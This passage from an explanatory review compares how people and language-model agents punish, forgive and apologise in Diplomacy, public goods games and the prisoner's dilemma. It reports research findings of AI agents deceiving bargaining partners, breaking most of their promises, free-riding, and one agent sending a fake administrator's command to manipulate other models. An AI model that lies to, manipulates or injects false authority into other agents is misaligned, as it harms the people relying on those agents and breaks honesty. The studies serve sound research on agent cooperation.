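The Diplomacy result is good evidence that Sanctioning Agents withstand simple opportunism, but a cleverer opponent might still exploit them. The Learned Deviator has only two adjustable numbers, and the researchers did not search for the best possible plan against a Sanctioning Agent. That kind of search revealed how to exploit the pricing programs.

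Optimisation doesn't by itself make agents honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) fine-tuned language-model bargaining agents on financial gain, and the agents got better deals but became more dishonest. A buyer that doesn't know what a car is worth may never find out that the seller misled it, in which case it can't retaliate. The Learned Deviator was also optimised only to win, but its partners detected every breach.

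### What sanctioning costs

While everyone keeps their contracts, Sanctioning Agents play exactly as honest negotiators do, so the threat of punishment does not hurt their results. They do worse only when they carry out the threat, and the loss is greater when many players break contracts, because each agent then subtracts several deviators' scores from its own and puts less weight on winning.

This gives a learning agent a reason to stop punishing. It would also gain a little by occasionally breaking a contract itself. Kramár and colleagues examined both incentives and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. This could not affect the main experiments, because the researchers had fixed the Sanctioning Agents' behaviour. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that cooperation could gradually erode among agents that keep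 learning. They suggest having the same agents meet over several games, or adding a reputation system, so that an agent that breaks a contract has more to lose.

### When a breach is a matter of opinion

A DeepMind contract is a list of permitted orders, and an agent breaks it by giving an order that isn't on the list. A Sanctioning Agent never forgives, much like grim trigger. But everyone sees the orders and the game carries them out without error, so the agent never punishes an honest partner by mistake.

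Language models make much vaguer promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), general-purpose models played the full game, negotiating in ordinary English. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out promises, and another judged whether the player had kept them. By this count, the four models examined broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average.

Those figures are rough. In a check on 50 messages, three judges gave the same answer 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.5). All three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so they may have made the same mistakes. The judges counted failures to act as breaches, and the game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some apparent betrayals may have been accidental. That could help explain why the models broke 66–76% of their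 promises to support another player's units, which requires a correctly written order, but only 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral, which may require none.

Permanent punishment makes such errors more harmful. If an agent wrongly sees a breach in 1% of the contracts its partner honours, the chance it will start punishing an honest partner within 80 contracts is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. An agent that has to interpret promises therefore needs a way to end the punishment, or a higher standard of proof before starting it.

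Even a clear mismatch between words and actions may do no harm. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move, and then chose its actual move. One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which the players split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal.

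Groups of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of their announcements in this game, and groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke 96.7%. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, earning an average of 2.99 each, almost the 3.00 that everyone gets if all order the cheap meal. The GPT agents ordered the expensive meal and got 2.00. An agent that punished every broken announcement would punish the Llama agents even though their broken announcements saved it money.

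In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Before designers give an agent a rule for punishing broken promises, they need to decide what counts as a promise, and the agent's partners need to know that definition.

### A threat that nobody can talk away

When another agent breaks a contract, a Sanctioning Agent's goal changes automatically. It never considers whether punishing is worthwhile, so unlike the cheat's victim in the opening section, it can't be talked out of punishing. The contracts also cover only moves, so an agent that breaks one has no way to apologise or argue its case.

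A language model that has been told to punish might still be talked out of it by its partner's messages. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to change their minds. In some trials Turkey sent a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey. The researchers report that the recipient stopped classing Turkey as an enemy in 31% of these attempts, and in 11% of attempts based on lying. All the recipients were copies of one fairly small model, Mistral-Small, with no instructions to resist, so stronger models may be harder to manipulate. Still, a designer who wants a credible threat would do better to put it in ordinary code that the model can't override, although this makes wrongful punishments harder to reverse.

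An outside authority can instead enforce agreements, so that the victim doesn't need to threaten anyone. Two recent benchmarks let language-model agents draft the contracts themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), each agent proposes a contract and the group votes to choose one. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares contracts ranging from formal to natural language. With this kind of enforcement, someone still has to decide what a vaguely worded contract means.

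### Enough of the game left to lose

The Learned Deviator usually waited until about four-fifths of the way through the game to break an agreement, when its partners had little time left to retaliate. Many real dealings between agents are so short that there is little time to retaliate at any point. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine leading language models in games played only once, where partners cannot retaliate, and found that the models readily broke public promises for their own benefit.

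Having time to retaliate doesn't deter a broken agreement if the victim is too weak to do much harm. The Learned Deviator's second threshold measures how much damage the other players could do, and an agent buying for a single bakery can't do much to a national supplier. Diplomacy players also can't escape punishment by returning under a new name, as BitTorrent cheats can.

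## Paying to punish free riders: people and language models compared

When a Sanctioning Agent attacks a contract-breaker, it alone bears the loss, while the other players share the benefit. Economists study this problem with the public goods game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma for groups. In their experiments, people often pay to punish members who don't do their share, and this often keeps the group cooperating. Language models have played similar games, but punishment has done much less to keep them cooperating.

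### A game for four players

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a typical version of the public goods game. Each of four players gets 20 tokens and chooses how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who contributed nothing. Contributing a token therefore costs a player 0.6 tokens and earns the other three a total of 1.2.

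If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player, Dan, keeps his 20 tokens, the pot holds 60, so he earns 20 + 24 = 44 and the others earn 24 each.

The others could retaliate as tit-for-tat would, by keeping their own tokens in the next round. But in a group this also hurts the members who contributed. If one contributor withholds 20 tokens, Dan loses 8, and so does each of the two remaining contributors, who may then stop contributing as well.

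A punishment stage lets players target Dan alone. After seeing what everyone contributed, each player can assign up to ten points to any other player. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

| | Each contributor earns | Dan earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Dan contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Dan contributes nothing, and the others assign him 3 points each | 21 | 17 | 80 |

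The nine points destroy 36 tokens, which leaves the group no better off than if nobody had contributed. But if Dan contributes in the next round, each of the others earns 32 tokens instead of 24, which more than makes up for the 3 they each spent on punishing him.

Free riding earns Dan an extra 12 tokens, so four points cancel his gain and a fifth makes it a loss. This assumes he would get no points for contributing. If he would get some, he has to expect more than four *extra* points for free riding before contributing is the better choice.

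### People who punish at their own expense

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), players punished free riders heavily, even though punishing cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further a free rider fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished.

In a later experiment, groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. According to Sigmund (2007), contributions fall without punishment in such experiments and quickly rise to almost 100% with it. They rise even if the groups change after every round and no two players meet twice. In that case, a punisher pays to reform a free rider whose future contributions will benefit only other people. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter argue that this willingness to punish helps explain why people cooperate with strangers.

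### Punishing the cooperators

Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and players never learned who had punished them. Players punished free riders about as much in one city as in another. But in some cities, they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne. In some other cities, players punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders.

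Revenge seems to be one reason. Players who received more punishment in one round gave more antisocial punishment in the next, and the effect was clear in seven of the 16 cities. A free rider who wants revenge has to guess who punished him, and high contributors are the most likely to have done it.

When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative. Where antisocial punishment was common, low contributors raised their contributions much less after being punished (the correlation across cities was −0.87). The arithmetic above may explain this. If Dan expects three points of punishment even when he contributes, he'll change his behaviour only if he expects more than seven for free riding.

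The comparison between cities can't show whether antisocial punishment lowers contributions or low contributions lead to antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how many of the other players cooperated. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, so low cooperation probably doesn't cause it. It is more likely that antisocial punishment reduces cooperation.

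The effect of punishment also depends on the rules of the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran their experiments in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is traditionally common. In the usual game it harmed cooperation, as Herrmann and colleagues had found. In a version where the lowest contribution determined the whole group's outcome, punishment raised contributions substantially, and players used it less.

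### "Winners don't punish"

Punishment can increase cooperation without raising average earnings. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma could cooperate, defect or pay to punish. Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008) reports that there were 104 players, all college students from the Boston area. Players who could punish cooperated more than a control group that could only cooperate or defect, but they earned no more on average. The highest earners tended not to punish at all.

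The researchers conclude that costly punishment "serves to escalate conflicts, not to moderate them", as quoted in National Geographic's *Winners don't punish*. The link between punishing and earning less is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a player who meets more defectors has more reason to punish and would earn less anyway. This doesn't affect the finding that average earnings didn't rise.

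This result is consistent with Fehr and Gächter's. In a two-player game, the victim can already retaliate against the defector for free by defecting too, so paying to punish adds little. In a group of four, withholding a contribution hurts everyone else, and paying to punish is the only way to single out the free rider.

### Who pays for the punishment

If Dan's three partners each assign him three points, they each end the round with 21 tokens. If one of them, Eve, leaves the punishing to the other two, Dan gets six points instead of nine and ends with 26 tokens instead of 17. He would have earned 32 by contributing, so he still has a reason to start contributing, though a weaker one. Eve keeps her 24 tokens and benefits as much as the others if he does, but if all three partners reason this way, nobody punishes Dan.

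This is the second-order problem. A player like Eve, who contributes to the pot but not to the punishment, is a second-order free rider. The group could punish her too, but someone would have to pay for that.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let people choose between punishing each other directly and paying a third party, like a sheriff, to do it. Most chose the third party if people who contributed but didn't pay for punishment were also punished, even though they had to pay it when there was nobody to punish. Once enough people pay, each has a reason to keep paying, because the third party will punish anyone who stops.

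### Language models that prefer rewards

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven language model agents play a 15-round game. Every round, each agent chose to join either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't, and then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally.

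Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. A token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, while a token spent on a reward gave the target 1. Each agent saw the last five rounds, but the others' names changed every round, so it couldn't punish a particular agent for what it did in earlier rounds. The instructions didn't give the agents a goal.

The table compares the models with the people in an earlier experiment that the researchers used as the basis for their own. The last four rows show "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini has low, medium and high reasoning settings.

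| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per 100 rewards | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 166 | almost none by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 6 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 5 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 88 | 30% |
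| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 71 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 8 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 | 69% |

(At its low setting, o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens and chose the sanctioning group 43% of the time.)

The Llama agents contributed as much as people did and joined the sanctioning group almost every time, but they hardly ever punished anyone. Rewards are a weak incentive in this game. If all seven agents are in one group, contributing 20 tokens costs an agent 20 − 32/7, or about 15.4 tokens. To make contributing worthwhile, the others would have to give the agent 16 more reward tokens for contributing than for not contributing, or threaten it with six punishment tokens for not contributing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence at all.

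The cooperation of the Llama and GPT-4o agents therefore probably didn't depend on the threat of punishment. This did no harm while all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Such a group would need to punish if it faced a determined free rider, but the experiment doesn't show what it would do then.

Punishment didn't help the reasoning models either. The o3-mini agents at the high setting used it most, relative to rewards, and earned the least, about 37 tokens a round, compared with the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. But the figures for these agents and for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

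### Why the reasoning models free-rode

The agents had to justify each decision, and the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the justifications by type. Agents whose contributions declined over time appealed to game-theoretic equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents that became more cooperative. They were also more likely to say outright that they wanted to benefit from others' contributions. One o1-mini agent noted that the group it had chosen had no way to enforce cooperation, and concluded that it should contribute nothing.

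These agents apparently reasoned correctly about a single round but gave little weight to how their choice would affect later rounds. This explanation is likely but not certain, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

Whether a model reasons also does not reliably predict whether it will free-ride. The o3-mini agents at the medium setting never free-rode, though they kept to middling contributions whatever happened. *CoopEval* found that newer models almost always defected in one-shot games, whether or not they reasoned first. Even GPT-4o, which never free-rode in the sanctioning experiment, did so about 80% of the time in a one-shot public goods game. *CoopEval* told its agents to maximise their own points, so the instructions and the number of rounds may matter as much as the model.

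### Punishment with no effect on contributions

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had language models play the same four-player game that Herrmann and colleagues used. "Level-k" in the title refers to a theory that sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason about each other. The models were all from the Qwen 2.5 family and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

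The table shows average contributions in the tenth and last round.

| | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | mostly low contributors |
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | no clear pattern |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | high contributors |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | no clear pattern |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | high contributors |
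| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | high contributors |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | low contributors |

Part of the contrast comes from the rounds without punishment. People's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' stayed flat or rose, so only people had a decline for punishment to prevent. But the 32B model's contributions ended at 8 tokens, 12 below the maximum, and punishment didn't raise them either, even though the model mostly punished the right agents.

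Teo's explanation is that the models pick a response that suits the general type of game and then stick to it. The 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when its instructions gave no fixed end to the game, but it generally didn't contribute less when told the current round was the last. An agent that doesn't adjust to what happens during the game won't learn from punishment.

The models also didn't seem to take revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave out in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. The 1.5B and 14B models were already biased against high contributors in round 1, before anyone had been punished, so revenge can't explain that bias.

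A simpler possible reason for the lack of retaliation is that the agents were never told they had been punished. Among the prompts printed with the study, the one that asks for punishments describes only the current round, and the sample history lists past contributions and earnings but no punishments. If the agents saw nothing else, they could at best have guessed from their earnings that someone had punished them.

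The agents answered in free text, and the software recorded zero punishment when it couldn't find a number in an answer, so the true amount of punishment may be higher than reported. Teo thinks this hardly affects the correlations, but false zeros scattered at random would weaken them.

The study is a working draft by a single author, and Teo asks others to replicate the results on who received punishment. All the models are small by current standards. The results are a reason not to assume that punishment is beneficial, but they don't show that larger models would ignore punishment.

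### Mediators and contracts

Groups have other ways to sustain cooperation. *CoopEval* compares four of them, using six models in four social dilemmas:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners every round and see how each partner has behaved. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
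- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator, which chooses their moves according to a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts.** Players agree in advance on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

In Dan's game, a mediator could contribute everyone's tokens if all four players delegate to it, and contribute nothing if anyone refuses. If the others delegate, Dan would earn 32 by delegating and 20 by refusing. This is still retaliation, but the mediator carries it out, so no player has to volunteer to do it.

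A contract could require anyone who contributes nothing to pay 5 tokens to each of the others. Free-riding would then earn Dan 44 − 15 = 29, less than the 32 he would get by contributing, so he would contribute. If he free-rode anyway, the fine would only move tokens from him to the people he took advantage of, so all four would end with 29 and the group's total would still be 116. Punishing him destroyed tokens and cut the total to 80.

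The agents drafted and voted on both the contracts and the mediators' plans. *CoopEval* measured results on a scale where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last two columns convert its average payoffs for two of the games to this scale.

| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma, two players | Public goods game, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
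| No mechanism | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% |
| Reputation | 32% | 41% | 17% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | 36% | 10% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% |

Repetition worked much less well with three players than with two. The payoffs can't explain the difference, because grim trigger deters defection in both games once δ reaches 1/2. One probable reason is that, as described earlier, a player who stops contributing hurts everyone in the group. The models may also have seen far more examples of the prisoner's dilemma in training.

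The models cooperated less when they had the fuller version of reputation. In theory, it should have helped, because it lets players keep track of each other's standing, as contrite tit-for-tat does, so that punishers keep their good name. The models defected at least 80% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also trusted newcomers with no record more than partners who had just cooperated.

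Contracts did best partly because they are easy to design well. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as profitable as defecting, whatever the other players did. The gains weren't always shared fairly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in that game, less than the 1.00 that everyone gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Each combination of models played only three times, so these figures are very uncertain.

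*CoopEval* also simulated users switching to whichever models earned more. Repetition, mediation and contracts then all reached at least 99% of full cooperation, while the games with no mechanism fell to 2%. Repetition can work as well as contracts if models that handle it badly fall out of use, but a designer whose agent has to deal with other people's agents can't count on that happening.

### Whether the human rule carries over

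A designer can't assume that punishment will sustain cooperation. For that to happen, players have to punish free riders rather than contributors, and the free riders have to respond by contributing more. Differences between cities show that neither is guaranteed, even among people. Before adding a punishment option, a designer should test for both with the models that will use it.

The newer models in *CoopEval* justified most of their decisions by their own payoff. An agent that reasons this way would probably contribute if free riding always led to a fine, but it would have little reason to pay to fine others. If so, the penalty should come from a contract or from whoever runs the system, not from the other agents. *CoopEval* didn't include costly punishment, so an experiment is still needed to compare the two approaches.

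## How language models retaliate, and what an apology changes

Researchers have used the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma to measure how readily language models retaliate and how readily they start cooperating again. More recently, they have let the models apologise.

### Measuring forgiveness

The usual measure of forgiveness is how often an agent cooperates right after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. If the bakery's agent ships sugar in 20 weeks when the yeast fails to arrive, and ships sugar again the following week on 5 of those occasions, its forgiveness rate is 25%.

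This rate can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because both retaliate immediately and score 0%. So researchers record how often an agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

| Rule | Both cooperated | Partner exploited it | It exploited its partner | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 100% | 33% | 100% | 33% |
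| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, played much like grim trigger. Akata and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that after its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, much as people did in the Harvard experiment.

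### Forgiveness in tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments against ten classic programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, with the same payoffs as the examples here. Each tournament had five phases, and programs that scored well got more copies in the next phase. Before each move, a model received the rules, the chance that the game would end after each round, and the moves so far in that game.

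The table shows the models' forgiveness rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku came out in 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. All three are small, fast models that newer generations have replaced.

| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 25% chance of ending | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| 75% chance of ending | 16.7% | 0% | – |
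| 10%, with a random player added in every phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| 10%, mostly language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Both models were more forgiving in the fourth tournament, where the researchers kept reintroducing a program that randomly cooperates half the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the models adapted to a noisier environment. But the models couldn't have known that the environment was noisier, because they had no memory of earlier games and nobody told them about the random player. The increase in forgiveness must come from the particular sequences of moves they faced, or from chance, since each tournament ran only once.

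Forgiving a random player is also a mistake. Cooperating with it earns an average of 1.5 points a round, while defecting earns 3, and neither choice affects what it does next. Forgiveness makes more sense with a partner whose van has broken down, because that partner intends to cooperate next time. The GPT-4 result is better evidence that a model can adjust to noise, because the researchers told the model about the mistakes.

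With a 75% chance of ending, δ is only 0.25, too low for any threat to deter defection at these payoffs. Gemini cooperated on 2% of its moves in that tournament and grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% of its moves and had died out by the third phase. (Its forgiveness rate there seems to rest on only six decisions.)

In the last tournament, Claude was the most forgiving model and still went from four copies to five, while GPT-4o mini fell from four to three. Gemini, the least forgiving, grew to six. Claude was also quicker to stop exploiting others. After getting away with a defection, it cooperated in the next round 65% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o mini. The changes in copy numbers are small and come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about which model's approach is best.

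### Strategies that models write in advance

A language model can write an agent's whole strategy in advance instead of choosing each move. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies in words, then used ChatGPT-4o to turn them into Python code. For each model and type of prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Games lasted 1,000 rounds, and in some, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

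One type of prompt described the game. A second also described the game, then asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy. A third described a real-world situation with the same structure, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and asked for a strategy before mentioning the game. The table shows the average points per round when two cooperative strategies from the same set played each other.

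| Prompt | ChatGPT-4o, no errors | ChatGPT-4o, 10% errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game described | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Game described, then self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Real-world situation | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

With 10% errors, two players that always try to cooperate would average 2.89, and two tit-for-tat players 2.25. With either game prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged less than both pairs. This may be partly because they often compared their own total score with the opponent's, which Axelrod advised against. An error puts one player ahead, and a strategy that tries to catch up may keep retaliating long afterwards.

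The real-world prompt removed much of the problem. Willis and colleagues suggest that a realistic situation helped Claude understand accidental defections. Asking the model to criticise its own work didn't help, so a designer can't rely on a general instruction to improve a strategy. Before using a written strategy, though, a designer can read it and test how it handles errors.

Errors also tended to help aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues simulated populations that started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players, and in which higher-scoring players were more likely to be copied. With ChatGPT-4o's real-world strategies, the aggressive players took over in 13% of simulations without errors and 23% of those with errors. The researchers suggest that errors can hide deliberate aggression, because a victim can't be sure that a defection was intended.

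### Grudges and steering

A story about earlier events in a game can change a model's decision even when the board is the same. Jain and Kumar (2026) tested this in *LUDOBENCH* using Ludo, a dice game in which players race their pieces home and can send opponents' pieces back to the start. They gave six models pairs of identical boards, one with a history in which an opponent had recently captured one of the model's pieces and one without such a conflict.

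Alibaba's Qwen-Plus chose a different move in 33% of pairs and DeepSeek-Chat in 20%, while the other four models did so in 0–6%. Jain and Kumar treat any change as a weakness because their reference program ignores the story. That seems too strict, since in one version of the story the opponent had captured the piece even though it had a safer move, which might be evidence of how it will play next. The measure also counts changes that don't hurt the opponent, so it doesn't show how often the models took revenge.

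Designers can also try to change a model's internal state directly. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works towards its next word. *Persona Vectors in Games* looks for the direction in these numbers that corresponds to forgiveness. The researchers, Johnathan Sun and Andrew Zhang, used Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and proceeded in three steps:

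1. They had the model answer the same questions with instructions to be forgiving and with instructions to be unforgiving.
2. They subtracted its average activations for the unforgiving answers from those for the forgiving ones. The difference is the "forgiveness vector" x.
3. While the model was playing a game, they replaced its activations a with a + βx. A positive β should make it more forgiving and a negative β less.

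A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how forgiving the answers were, and its ratings rose with β in all the games. But the steered model often acted less forgivingly. It did so in the games about trusting a partner that had previously kept everything, in the costly punishment game and in the choice between two partners. In the trust games, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but then sent a cautious $30 or so out of $100. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with its partner's difficulties and stress what it could gain by investing.

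Negative steering was unreliable too, and in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma it raised the forgiveness ratings. The study tested one small model, and larger ones may respond differently. Still, a developer who checked only the wording of the answers would have thought the steering worked.

### Why an apology has to cost something

If the brewery's agent could convince the bakery's agent that the missing yeast was an accident, neither would need to retaliate. But a cheat can also say it was an accident. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, explain that apologies can end a spiral of retaliation if the apologizer has to give something up to make them, or if they are impossible to fake. A breakdown record from an independent carrier might be close to impossible to fake. Most research on apologies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has studied those that require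 the apologizer to give something up.

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and their co-authors have built several models of costly apology. In Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, the players make an agreement before they start:

1. One player proposes that both cooperate for as long as the game lasts, and pays a small fee to set this up.
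2. If the partner accepts, they play. Now and then a player who means to cooperate defects by mistake.
3. A player who has defected can apologise, at a fixed cost. If the partner forgives, the agreement continues.
4. Otherwise the agreement ends and the offender pays compensation. Each player then follows a fallback rule for the remaining rounds, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection.

*Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* (Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of a population in which successful strategies spread. Without apologies, the most successful players cooperated until an agreement broke down and then defected for the rest of the game. This strategy, which is grim trigger with a contract, did better at every error rate than falling back on tit-for-tat.

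Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues write that the amount offered in an apology has to be "high enough (yet not too high)". In this model a player gives up 1 point a round by cooperating, and in the simulation one move in ten went wrong. If players offered less than about 1 point per apology, the population filled up with players who made agreements, defected every round and apologised every time, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone. Above that amount, players who cooperated and apologised for their mistakes did best, and there was more cooperation than with revenge. But if the amount was too high, players did better by taking revenge than by apologising and forgiving.

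A simplified version of the bakery example shows where the two limits come from. Suppose the bakery's agent accepts every apology that comes with a payment of *a*. A brewery agent that keeps its yeast every week and pays each time earns 5 − *a* per week, compared with the 3 it would earn by shipping. The payment deters this only if *a* is more than T − R = 2.

Now suppose the brewery's agent is honest and its van breaks down. It can pay *a* and return to earning 3 a week, or refuse and earn 1 a week under permanent mutual defection. If there are no further accidents and no other compensation, paying is worthwhile as long as

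*a* < δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 18, so any payment between 2 and 18 works. The upper limit falls to 3 at δ = 0.6 and to 2 at δ = 1/2, which leaves no suitable amount. Grim trigger has the same threshold, so a costly apology can't deter cheating in a relationship too short for threats to work. But it can save a longer relationship after an accident, whereas grim trigger would end it.

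A payment of 3 is within the range that works, and would give the bakery what it would have earned if the yeast had arrived. The best amount also depends on how well the agents can detect a missing shipment, because an agent that cheats pays only for the defections that are detected.

The agreement also seems to matter. According to *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a later overview of this research, players who haven't made commitments to each other seldom apologise, especially if apologising reduces their payoff. One likely reason is that a player who has promised nothing owes no compensation if it stays silent.

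### Free apologies from four language models

A language model can easily write a polite apology and then make a move that doesn't match it. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether apologies matched the moves that followed in four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral AI's Mistral Large 3. They ran the experiments between August and October 2026.

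The researchers told two copies of the same model that, in an earlier round, both had cooperated, both had defected, or one had exploited the other. The agents hadn't actually played this round. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason for its decision from a list. After seeing each other's decisions, messages and reasons, the agents played one round, in which each chose to cooperate or defect, and the trial ended.

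The payoffs were penalty points, so lower was better. An agent that exploited its partner got 0 and the partner got 10. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 2 points, or 5 in a "harsh" version, and mutual defection gave each 6 or 8. The researchers repeated every combination of model, penalties and previous outcome ten times, which gave 480 records. Another 7,680 came from trials in which the agents also learned what had happened one round earlier and who had apologised then. A further 480 trials allowed compensation, bringing the total to 8,640 records.

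GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely otherwise. Mistral, by contrast, apologised almost every time its partner had exploited it. Claude's apologies depended heavily on whether its partner had apologised before. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the round before, but 23% if only Claude had.

The table shows how often each agent cooperated after an apology without compensation. In the last two columns, both agents had defected, so there was no single offender.

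| | Offender, after exploiting its partner | Victim | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologizing, but their victims often retaliated anyway. This isn't necessarily a failure, because contrite tit-for-tat requires an offender to make amends by cooperating while its victim defects. The trial ended after that move, so it doesn't show whether the victim would have gone back to cooperating or kept defecting.

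Claude offenders that didn't apologise cooperated only 41% of the time and their victims 46%, both far below the figures in the table. This fits the idea that Claude's apologies encouraged cooperation. But Ufeoshi and colleagues let the agents decide when to apologise, so whatever led Claude to apologise in some trials may also have led it to cooperate. The same comparison is barely possible for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, because they almost always apologised after defecting.

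To test whether an apology changes the victim's response, researchers would have to choose at random which defections include one. Without that, the experiment provides more evidence about whether an agent keeps its promises than about the effect of its apology.

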